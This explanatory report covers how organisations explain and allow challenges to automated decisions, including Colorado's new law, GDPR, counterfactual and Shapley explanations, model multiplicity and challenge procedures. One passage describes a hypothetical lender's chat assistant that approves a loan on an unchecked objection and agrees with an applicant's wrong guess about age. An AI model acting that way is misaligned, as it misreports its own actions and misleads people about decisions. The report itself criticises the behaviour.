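In 2024 Colorado passed what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI, still pending in May, delays it. The replacement dropped the duties to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Most of what remains concerns notices, corrections and human review.

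Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. It does not exempt small companies. Before using such software, a deployer must give clear notice, which can be a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The attorney general must adopt rules on the details by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

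The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the deployer to state the principal reasons for a decision specifically. If one of those reasons was an inference about the person, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. For example, a landlord who charged a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to disclose the score and say that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

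A deployer that can't explain how its software influenced a decision would break this rule. The draft is stricter here than Herrera and Calderón's LoBOX framework, which allows such software with extra safeguards.

The draft protects the affected person less than the EU's approach does when trade secrets are involved. A deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so, and it doesn't first have to show them to a court or regulator.

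The Colorado Department of Law would let lenders use the federal credit notice to state their reasons. They would have to send it within 30 days of the decision and add instructions for correcting data, requesting a human review and finding out more about the system. A refused borrower could therefore learn less about the lender's inferences than a tenant whose landlord sends no federal notice. However, she could follow a link to a list that must name the data's original source and any intermediary. For the invented applicant, those would be the credit bureau and the furniture shop. She would probably learn more from seeing the name of a shop she had never used than from the stated reason.

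### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must tell | Before or after the decision | General logic or case-specific reasons | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation that controls the data | Usually before | General logic | At collection; normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| GDPR Article 15 | Same | After, on request | How the system used this person's data | One month; up to three for complex requests | Same; trade secrets and others' data, weighed case by case |
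| AI Act Article 26 | Deployer | No time stated | Only that a system is in use | None stated; duty starts 2 December 2027 | Systems outside Annex III |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer | After, on request | System's role and main elements of the decision | None stated; start date disputed | Cases that other EU law covers; critical infrastructure |
| US credit laws | Lender | After | Specific principal reasons | 30 days from a complete application | Lender may offer reasons on request instead |
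| California | Business | Before; more on request | General at first; logic and personal output on request | At or before collection; normally 45 days for requests | Smaller businesses; human involvement; much financial data |
| Colorado | Deployer | Short notice before; disclosure after | Specific principal reasons, under the draft rules | 30 days from the decision | Trade secrets; trivial or clerical uses |

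Human involvement makes the largest difference to whether an explanation is owed. If an employee reviews the model's recommendation carefully and can reject it, the duties to explain automated decisions under the GDPR and California's rules may not apply. Colorado's law and American credit law would still apply. In some places, an organisation can therefore owe people less explanation after improving its decisions by adding a competent reviewer.

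### Two notices

Suppose a company in Colorado uses software to recommend which job applicants to interview. In January 2027, it writes to someone it has not chosen:

> We have not selected you for an interview. We used an automated system to help make this decision, and a recruiter reviewed its recommendation. The main reason is the length of your relevant employment. You can use this link to find information about the system, your right to correct your data and how to request a human review.

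This would probably satisfy the August draft, which gives "credit score and length of employment" as an example of sufficiently specific reasons. The applicant knows what kind of fact counted against her, but not what the company believes the fact to be. The company could have written this instead:

> We have not selected you for interview as a warehouse supervisor. Our system counted four months of relevant experience, and it usually recommends people with at least twelve. It included your job at Hill Storage but left out your two years at Parkway Freight because it classed that job as driving. The recruiter saw the system's summary but not your CV. If you supervised staff at Parkway, you can tell us by 12 February. Dana Ortiz, who can add you to the interview list, will read your reply before interviews start on 19 February.

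She can now say that she ran a team of six at Parkway. She also learns that the recruiter never read her CV, a fact the company has little incentive to volunteer. The dates matter too, because a company that used its full 30 days might legally send the notice after hiring someone else.

### Why sufficient reasons may not help

The gap between four months and twelve comes from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's October draft. *Making review rights usable*, which summarizes the comment on the research website Contestability, contrasts those figures with a statement that an employer considered "employment information". An applicant given the figures can question the record, how the employer applied its criterion, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also wants employers to separate what produced the software's output from their own reasons for acting on it, and to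 protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

Work by Stewart and by Huang and Grote, also from 2026, supports parts of this, since people can't gather evidence for a review without knowing which fact to dispute. More detail is not always better, though. The Delft interviewees were not satisfied with the weighted factors, which went beyond what most of these laws require.

None of this research measured whether people who received better notices were more often able to get wrong decisions reversed. The argument that people need a specific fact to dispute is still persuasive when the mistake is factual. It is less persuasive when someone objects to the criterion itself, since telling someone she has four months' experience doesn't help her show that a twelve-month requirement is unreasonable.

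### The case for the present rules

An organisation can also send everyone a short notice and give details only to those who ask, which is roughly how Article 15 and the Colorado draft work. Most people will not dispute most decisions and have little use for a long letter. Broad categories of reasons are easier to state correctly at scale, and they reveal less to competitors or to people trying to game a model.

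Cost is the main objection to going further. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of Colorado's October draft exceed the statute or are unworkable. The final rules may arrive only shortly before they take effect, and the department has not published figures for compliance costs. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to prepare, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

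The objection about cost is stronger for some duties than for others. A lender that buys data from several brokers may struggle to name the original source of every item, and a small landlord may depend entirely on a software supplier for an explanation. But the employer in the example already has the four-month figure, and the lender already has the furniture shop's entry. Adding the fact to the letter would usually mean changing a template, and might save staff from answering a call about it later.

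## Which explanations give grounds to overturn a decision

A specific, accurate notice can still give the applicant no way to show that the refusal was wrong. Researchers have developed several techniques for explaining a model's individual predictions, and they often name contesting decisions as one use. The lender's formula is the easiest way to see what the hypothetical loan applicant could prove with each technique.

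### The lender's formula

The model uses only income and missed payments. It first calculates the log-odds, a measure of how likely she is to repay:

> log-odds = 0.35 + 0.6 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 0.4 × missed payments

It then converts the log-odds into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The lender's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39.

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
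|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | €2,500 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.74 | Refuse |
| Without the false entry | €2,500 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.81 | Approve |
| Recorded data, higher income | About €3,060 | 2 | 1.39 | Just over 0.80 | Approve |

Either removing the false entry or earning about €560 more a month would be enough to reverse the refusal, but earning more would leave the false entry on her file.

### Counterfactual explanations

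*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made the original case for counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice later suggested could be sufficient under the GDPR. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal it.

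A computer finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the facts that would produce the desired result. It has to compare unlike changes, such as €560 of income and one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by €600 and missed payments by one, the income change counts as 0.93 and the missed payment as 1, so the lender tells her that a higher income would have changed the decision. If incomes vary by €500, the income change counts as 1.12, so the lender tells her about the missed payment instead. Whether she gets a clue to the false entry would therefore depend on how much other applicants' incomes vary.

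Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades, and found that the choice of measure greatly affected the results. One measure of closeness produced absurd suggestions, including a negative grade average from before law school. The measure described above left earlier grades alone and mostly changed the entrance exam score, but for the two black students in their examples it also changed race. For one of them, the conditions for an average predicted grade were an exam score of 33.5 "and you were 'white'".

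Wachter and colleagues argue for using counterfactuals in disputes mainly because they help people find errors in data. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and the right to correct them is of little use if she doesn't know which ones mattered. A counterfactual narrows the search. If it shows that low income led to a refusal, an applicant can check whether the lender has her income right. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most helpful. The loan applicant would need that variety, because the figure of €3,060 a month would lead her to check only her income, which the lender recorded correctly.

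### LIME, Shapley values and Anchors

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each fact matters for people similar to the applicant. It generates many slightly altered versions of her data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Near her own data, the formula would show that an extra €1,000 of income raises the probability by about 0.12 and that each missed payment lowers it by about 0.08.

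Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players who produced it together. Here they divide the difference between her score and a comparison score. Suppose the comparison is an applicant who earns €3,500, has no missed payments and scores 0.92, which is 0.18 higher than her score. Changing the income to hers first lowers the score by 0.06, and adding her missed payments then lowers it by 0.12. In the opposite order, the missed payments lower it by 0.08 and the income by 0.10. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.10 to the missed payments and 0.08 to her income. A different comparison applicant would produce different numbers.

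An anchor is a rule whose conditions are sufficient to fix the model's decision, so that in similar cases the decision almost never changes when other facts do. For this applicant, one anchor is "refuse if there are two or more missed payments and income is below €3,000". This rule always holds in this simple model, but in a more complex one it might hold for 95% of the cases the method samples.

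All three would mention missed payments and might prompt her to ask which ones. But they describe how the model treats the data it received, so she could not learn from any of them that an entry is false.

### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues work out what would justify a reversal by distinguishing three decisions that a lender could have in mind. In their notation, 1 means approve and 0 means refuse. The applicant's true facts are x and the recorded ones are x̃. The true probability of repayment is p, the model's estimate is p̂, and the threshold is τ (tau), here 0.80.

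| Decision | Formula | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Approve if she will in fact repay (y = 1) |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve if her true facts give her a true chance above 0.80 |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve if the model's estimate from the recorded data is above 0.80 |

A decision is "normatively correct" if it achieves what the lender says it wants, which is to lend to people who repay, whether or not it is morally right. The epistemically correct decision is the best the lender could make from income and missed payments alone, given the risk it accepts. If the lender refuses someone who had a 0.75 chance of repaying and would have repaid, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively wrong.

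Comparing these decisions produces four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | Condition | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d* | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Her true facts justified approval at the lender's own threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | The model would decide wrongly about someone similar |
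| Somewhere inaccuracy | p̂(x′) ≠ p(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | The model would give someone similar a wrong probability |

Only the first two levels concern the decision about the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues tie them to the lender's own principles because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. A lender that claims to approve everyone above 0.80 should approve an applicant who shows that she belongs in that group. This approach does little to help an applicant who thinks the 0.80 threshold is too strict.

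### Why an error nearby is not enough

An explanation describes what the model does, so an applicant who wants to show a mistake also needs some idea of what a good model would do. Freiesleben and colleagues pair each technique with a common intuition: similar people should get the same decision (counterfactuals), more income should not hurt an application (LIME), and certain facts should be enough for approval (Anchors). They assume the intuition is correct, which favors the applicant, and ask what follows when the explanation conflicts with it.

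One example uses 1,000 German credit records. A model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. A slightly larger loan should not be easier to get, so something has gone wrong, but the error could be the hypothetical approval rather than the refusal. The lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both. The model was deliberately overfitted and was right 68% of the time, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

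They use an artificial case to show that a counterfactual explanation can expose a real error without giving a refused applicant grounds to overturn the decision. Each applicant has a single number x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. It correctly refuses an applicant at 0.20, whose estimate is 0.40. The counterfactual is that the model would have approved the applicant at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. Applicants at 0.20 and 0.26 are nearly identical and both should be refused, so the counterfactual exposes a real error. However, the error is the approval at 0.26, and the refusal at 0.20 is still correct.

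LIME gives even weaker grounds for overturning a decision. For an applicant at 0.60 in the same model, it would show that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction. The estimate is wrong, at 0.80 instead of 0.60, but the model correctly approves this applicant and everyone within 0.1 of them. The wrong direction might also come from LIME's own linear formula if that formula doesn't fit the model closely. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse Shapley values in less detail, but they suggest in a footnote that one version would be even less reliable, because it depends on the model's predictions for people very different from the applicant.

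The argument is weaker for Anchors. In Freiesleben and colleagues' artificial example, the human rule that conflicts with the Anchor does not apply to the applicant. If a correct rule did apply to her, such as one that guarantees a loan to anyone with enough savings to repay it, the refusal would contradict that rule and she would have a good ground for reversal. The Anchor would add little to that ground. Her main difficulty would be persuading the lender that the rule is correct.

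A model's error on a nearby case might still be enough to start a review, and Huang and Grote define contestability by this lower standard. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such an error can be a starting point, but most models make errors somewhere, so nearly every refused applicant could find one. Moreira and colleagues include LIME and SHAP (a widely used method for estimating Shapley values) among the ways to contest opaque models. This is partly because they define contestability more broadly, since an error about someone else can still help improve a system's future decisions.

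### Counterfactuals and discrimination

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical grounds for a challenge, such as discrimination, where counterfactuals are more powerful. An employer may be unable to defend rejecting a candidate who would have been offered an interview had they been white, even if the model's prediction was accurate. Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual could be enough to demand that the decision be revoked, even if race was not the main reason and a smaller change to something else would also have changed the outcome.

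The counterfactual is often only part of the evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose discrimination case concerned personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. If he showed that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would establish that the test mattered. He would also need to show that his condition lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from previous jobs could help him show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same test result might have none.

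Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Someone who checked each characteristic separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

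Advice on getting a better decision next time leaves out characteristics such as race and age, because people can't change them. A lender that designs its counterfactual explanations to give such advice will therefore tend to omit the ones that would reveal discrimination.

### Wrong data about the person

The invented applicant has a simpler ground for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a decision is epistemically contestable if the person can prove that a recorded fact is wrong and that correcting it changes the result. They assume that the model itself is correct, which the lender can hardly dispute because it used that model to refuse her.

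Both conditions matter. If an applicant had the same false entry and an income of €2,300, correcting the entry would raise her score from 0.72 to 0.79, and the lender would still refuse her. She should get her record corrected, but she has not shown that the refusal was wrong.

The loan case also shows why looking for faults in the model can be a waste of time. Suppose the lender's formula gives exactly the right probability for every combination of income and missed payments. No technique would find an error in it, but the refusal would still be wrong because the lender gave it false information.

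Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion using an invented applicant, Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank's records overstate her debts relative to her income. She may notice that her actual ratio is low enough if the bank tells her the highest ratio it would have accepted, but not if it gives her a counterfactual about something else. They conclude that the bank should ask her to confirm its records and then run the application again. This would also have protected the loan applicant better than counterfactuals, because it doesn't depend on which explanation an applicant receives.

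After finding the false entry, she still needs to know whether it changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues want to let people test a limited set of alternative inputs, so she could enter one missed payment and see 0.81. Huang and Grote similarly propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the lender. Since most people would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also give them a case worker who understands the model, the field and earlier disputes.

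The main reason for a limit is that answers reveal the model. The lender's formula has three unknown numbers, so the applicant could work out all of them from her own exact score and two well-chosen questions. Real models usually have far more inputs, though a competitor could make up for this by asking far more questions. Answers can also expose other people's personal data, and they help people with time and money to game the model. The lender could reduce these risks by answering only "approve" or "refuse", which would be enough for someone with a false entry. Neither paper tested its proposal on real applicants, so it is unclear how many questions applicants would need.

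### Overlooked facts

Sometimes the recorded data are right but leave out something important. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, for example, the student can produce early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues call such additional facts overruling evidence. In a loan decision based on recorded data x, an additional fact E overrules the prediction when P(repay | x) is below the approval threshold and P(repay | x, E) is above it.

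Suppose both missed payments really were the applicant's, but she has €10,000 in savings and the model ignores savings. The refusal may be the best decision the lender could make from income and missed payments alone, but a bad one given her savings. Nobody can observe in advance whether an applicant would repay, so evidence like her savings is the closest most applicants can get to showing that they would have.

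Counterfactuals can help people find facts of this kind. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue and would not be if he ate meat. The likely reason is that vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. He can use the counterfactual to work out which assumption to challenge, although he needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to do so.

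Freiesleben and colleagues argue mathematically for considering extra evidence, on the grounds that a lender that uses more facts will on average make no more normatively wrong decisions than one that uses fewer. Their proof works when the approval threshold is 0.5, but the claim can fail at 0.80. Suppose 200 applicants each appear to have a 0.81 chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 38 default. A new fact then splits them into 100 people with a 0.83 chance and 100 with a 0.79 chance. The lender now approves the first group, 17 of whom default, and refuses the second, 79 of whom would have repaid. Wrong decisions rise from 38 to 96.

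Extra evidence improves the lender's expected profit if the threshold reflects its costs. If the lender earns €500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €2,000 on a default, it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.80. In this example, its profit rises from €5,000 to €7,500. The lender therefore has its own reason to consider new facts, but they will not always help applicants as a group.

An individual with favourable evidence still has a good argument, though it is hard to settle. The lender has no model that includes savings, so nobody can calculate her new probability. She has to explain why €10,000 makes enough difference to overturn the decision, and a person at the lender has to judge whether she is right.

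### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices when they build a model, including which data to use, which settings to try and which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is called predictive multiplicity. The group of similarly accurate models is called a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

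Suppose the lender could have used any of ten equally accurate models, and four would have approved the applicant on her recorded data while six would have refused her. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement with a conflict ratio, the number of models in the smaller group divided by the total. Her ratio is 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

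Freiesleben and colleagues show that this ratio sets a minimum on how often the models are wrong about her, provided her recorded data are correct. Six of the ten models are wrong if approval is the correct decision, and four are wrong if refusal is. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This shows that the lender's method of building models is unreliable for people like her, which is a weaker claim than that her refusal was wrong. The 40% is not the probability that the refusal was wrong, because all six models that refused her might be right.

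The ratio also depends on how the lender assembles the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues ran an experiment with artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so good models should have split evenly on them. They missed much of this disagreement when they trained 10,000 models on the same data, but found most of it with just 200 models trained on random resamples of the data. A lender that wanted its decisions to look certain could train every model on the same data.

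"Equally good" can be a loose description too. Frohnapfel and colleagues included models within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy. In their test on US employment data, the best model was about 78% accurate, so a model that was 68% accurate could still count. An applicant could reasonably complain if six good models disagreed with four others that were just as good, but would have a weaker complaint if the four were clearly worse.

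### Whether disagreement should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as one kind of evidence that can be enough to overturn a decision, unless the decision maker has a good reason to prefer the model it used. Frohnapfel and colleagues more cautiously propose that providers give deployers a tool for checking each person's conflict ratio, with human oversight when the ratio is high. Kristof Meding co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for the idea.

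The best evidence on what happens when an institution resolves disagreement between models in people's favour comes from Catalan prisons, which have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest had scores near the threshold.

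They then tested a policy of giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produced. They call it "a built-in appeal", because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have achieved. The comparison is with a single model of the same simple, points-based kind, on 1,881 releases from 2019:

| Result | Single model | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not reoffend but whom the model labelled as likely to | 43% | 28% |
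| People who reoffended but whom the model labelled as unlikely to | 17% | 31% |
| Correct predictions overall | 65% | 71% |

That amounts to roughly 200 fewer people wrongly labelled high-risk and 75 to 80 more reoffenders missed. Part of the gain in accuracy probably has little to do with disagreement. The training data contained too few people who had stayed out of prison, so the models tended to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest score partly corrected for this. The researchers did not test the policy with prison staff, who make the final assessments.

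Singh and Castillo argue for this policy when a decision punishes someone and the law already gives the individual the benefit of the doubt. It is harder to justify for loans, because a loan the borrower can't repay also harms the borrower. The policy also becomes more lenient with every model the institution adds, because one favourable model is enough. Four of the lender's ten models approve the loan applicant. If the lender had 200 models, it would probably find at least one approval for almost any applicant near the threshold.

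Reversing such refusals could also be expensive. If 0.74 is the applicant's true chance of repaying, the lender loses an average of €150 on each loan like hers. If the four favourable models are right and her chance is 0.84, it gives up an average of €100 on each refusal. The lender cannot tell from the split alone which figure is right. The same doubt applies to people approved by six models to four, yet nobody suggests cancelling their loans.

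A four-to-six split therefore seems a good reason to look at the application again, but not enough by itself to reverse the refusal. It should make the lender more willing to accept other evidence, such as savings, because its own prediction carries less weight. Finding such cases would cost little for a lender with a simple formula, which could train 200 versions in seconds. It would cost much more for a large model, especially if each alternative had to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the one in use. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

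When models disagree on a case, passing it to a human also assumes that the person will take the disagreement into account. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, notes that earlier research generally did not test whether disagreement between models affects the decisions people make with them.

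## Asking questions and lodging a challenge

Evidence helps an applicant only if she can find it and has somewhere to send it. Teachers in Houston who lost their jobs after software scored their performance couldn't find the evidence they needed. The company behind the software treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets. The teachers argued that they could not "meaningfully challenge" their dismissal, according to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine.

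A challenge interface is the web page, phone line or office desk where people can ask about a decision or object to it. It should handle both, because most people have to ask questions before they know what to object to.

### Five questions

Herrera and colleagues want people to be able to ask "why", "why not" and "what if", and to trace where the data came from. It would also help the hypothetical loan applicant to ask who made the decision.

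| Question | Answer in the loan case | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Two missed payments and an income of €2,500 lowered the score most | Choose which fact to look into |
| Why not? | She scored 0.74, and the lender approves above 0.80 | See how far short she fell |
| What if? | With one missed payment, the lender would have approved her | Judge whether an error is worth pursuing |
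| What data? | €310 owed to a furniture shop; the credit bureau matched her name and birth date but no address | Recognise that the debt isn't hers |
| Who decided? | The model alone; a credit officer can change the result | Send the challenge to someone with authority |

She can see the error in the answer about data, and she learns from the "what if" answer that the error changed the result. If the interface answered only "why", she would know roughly as much as she did from the refusal letter.

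People also ask questions that aren't in this table. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes interviews with 24 people with no previous knowledge of algorithms. Half of them discussed an Austrian system that predicts whether job-seekers will find work, and half discussed a health wristband. Each person had 30 minutes to question the interviewer before a simulated public vote on adopting the system. Many of their questions were about purpose and effects, such as "What is the intention of deploying the system?" Those who thought the system was risky focused on intentions and consequences, while those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked.

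*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need this information about purpose to decide whether to contest a decision at all. That seems right for someone who objects to the system itself, but the information matters less to someone with a wrong entry on her file. The 24 interviewees were also voting on a system rather than disputing a decision. The Delft interviewees first wanted to know why the system had flagged them.

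Halfway through their time, the 24 interviewees received a list of questions that researchers had compiled for AI practitioners. The list was rather technical, but it included questions they found relevant and had not thought of. A lender could similarly put suggested questions beside an empty text box. Huang and Grote suggest another prompt, a short public document listing the facts that the model relies on most. They also compare a good case worker to a doctor who knows what to ask about an unexplained headache when the patient has no idea which habits matter.

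Answers can also give people too much confidence. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the 24 interviews, found that confidence rose after the explanations, although people had trouble finding information and judging how well they understood it.

### Answering by chat

A chat tool seems a natural way to answer such questions. In an earlier study that Schmude describes, 30 people in Vienna learned about the job-seeker system through slides with written comments, spoken comments or interactive controls. People welcomed the spoken version because they could talk through their thoughts, while those with written comments tended to forget things or struggle to apply them. These were in-person interviews in 2022, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

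A chat tool could be most useful for correcting misreadings. In the loan case, Shapley values attributed 0.10 of the gap between the applicant and a stronger one to her two missed payments. She might reasonably halve this, conclude that removing one missed payment would raise her score from 0.74 to 0.79, and give up. Her score would actually rise to 0.81, which is enough for approval. She couldn't tell from the numbers alone that Shapley values can't answer a "what if" question.

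*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a tool that shows an applicant's data and score in one pane and the explanation in another, with a third pane for conversation. When someone draws a conclusion that the explanation can't support, the tool explains why and offers a second explanation that can answer their question. The first explanation stays on the screen so that people can compare the two.

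The researchers tested the tool online with six groups that received different types of explanation and differed in whether and how they could ask about it. Participants studied two sample applicants and then took the main assessment without the chat, which was sensible because nobody could copy the tool's answers. But participants interpreted strangers' cases, and someone who reads an explanation correctly may still miss a false entry in their own file.

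In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) gave explanations organised around questions to eight focus groups and 12 individuals. The groups made sense of the material together but relied heavily on social dynamics. People working alone concentrated better but had nobody to discuss the material with.

### The challenge form

Once the applicant knows what is wrong, she needs a form that turns her complaint into something a reviewer can decide. Four fields cover most of it:

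| Field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refusal of my application of 3 March for €8,000 |
| Ground | A fact about me is wrong: I never owed €310 to the furniture shop |
| Evidence | A letter from the shop giving its customer's address, which is not mine |
| Remedy sought | Remove the entry, score me again and tell the credit bureau |

The remedy field is easy to leave out, but without it a reviewer might approve the loan without correcting the false entry, which the next lender could then see.

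Dignum and colleagues list several grounds for a challenge, which a form could offer in plain words. A person might say that the decision is unfair, that a fact is wrong, or that the organisation chose the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. They might also point to a similar person who got a different answer, or dispute how something was classified, as when a lender treats adult children as dependants. The form should also accept "I'm not sure", because many people can describe what happened but not say which ground applies.

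Evidence should be optional at this stage. The lender already holds the log that shows the incomplete match, so it is better placed than the applicant to start checking the entry.

Before designing the form, an organisation has to decide what people may contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) takes this list from *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021). It also distinguishes between two legal approaches. A "contestation rule" fixes details in advance, such as the notice, the time allowed to complain and to respond, and the form of the complaint. A "contestation standard" establishes only a right to contest and leaves the details to others. The right in Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to a standard, so the lender largely designs the procedure for challenging its own decisions.

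### What happens on receipt

The lender should acknowledge the challenge at once, in a message that the applicant can rely on later:

> We received your challenge on 10 March at 14:20. Samira Haddad, a credit officer who can change the decision, will answer by 24 March. We have saved your original score, the data behind it and the version of the model we used. Your application stays open until then, so you don't need to apply again. If you have not heard from us by 24 March, you can take your case to our complaints manager.

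A deadline only helps if something happens when the lender misses it. In this message, the applicant has the right to go to someone more senior if the lender doesn't reply in time.

The lender also has to save the original output and the decision log before anyone reruns the model. Otherwise a corrected score might overwrite the first one, and nobody could find out what went wrong. A challenge should also stop any scheduled deletion, since the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could run out during a long dispute. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026), which concerns public bodies, includes adverse inference among the remedies when a body has no logs, meaning that a court would assume the missing record would have counted against the body. This would give organisations a reason to keep records that might embarrass them.

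Whether to suspend the decision during the review depends on the harm that waiting would do. Suppose an agency decides to stop a benefit of €900 a month and the review takes two months. If the agency keeps paying and turns out to be right, it may not recover all of the €1,800. If it stops paying and turns out to be wrong, it can send the claimant the €1,800 but can't undo an eviction in the meantime, which is a strong reason to keep paying. The answer may be different when suspension would put others at risk, for example if a ride-hailing company has removed a driver after a passenger reported an assault.

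Refusing a loan leaves the applicant's situation unchanged, so there is little to suspend during a challenge. The lender can still keep the application open so that she doesn't have to start again.

### Why an objection should not change the answer

Suppose the applicant tells the lender's chat assistant that the missed payment isn't hers, and the assistant replies that her score is now 0.81 and her loan is approved. The result happens to be right, but the assistant has checked nothing, and someone who did miss the payment could type the same sentence. The lender would soon have to withdraw such approvals or stop accepting objections by chat.

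A system that gives way under pressure also rewards persistence. People who accept the first answer, perhaps because they are shy or writing in a second language, would do worse than more persistent people with the same facts.

The assistant can do as much damage by agreeing with a wrong guess about the reasons for a decision. The lender's formula doesn't use age. If the applicant suggests that the lender refused her because of her age, and the assistant politely says she is probably right, she may spend weeks arguing a ground that doesn't exist.

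An objection should therefore prompt a search for evidence and send the case to someone who can assess it. The assistant can ask for any proof she has, but the score should change only when the credit officer corrects the data. A lender could test its assistant by submitting the same objection politely, angrily and five times in a row, then once with the shop's letter attached, and checking that only the letter affects how the case proceeds.

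### Checking a decision against rules

Some researchers want software to examine the challenge itself. Aler Tubella and colleagues (2020) note in *Contestable Black Boxes* that an explanation of a decision doesn't show whether the decision followed the rules, and they propose combining established software engineering with rule-based checks.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) applies a check of this kind to CalFresh, California's food benefit. In one example, a notice tells someone that her benefits have ended because her gross income is above the limit for a household of one. The system extracts the key terms, and a language model, OpenAI's o1, turns the reason into a logical rule:

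> If gross income > the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible.

The system then retrieves the state regulation and passes everything to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. Here they can, so the reason supports the decision. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

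This check could catch notices whose reasons don't support their results. It would not help a claimant whose income the agency had recorded wrongly, because it takes the stated reason as given, and the termination would be consistent with the false income.

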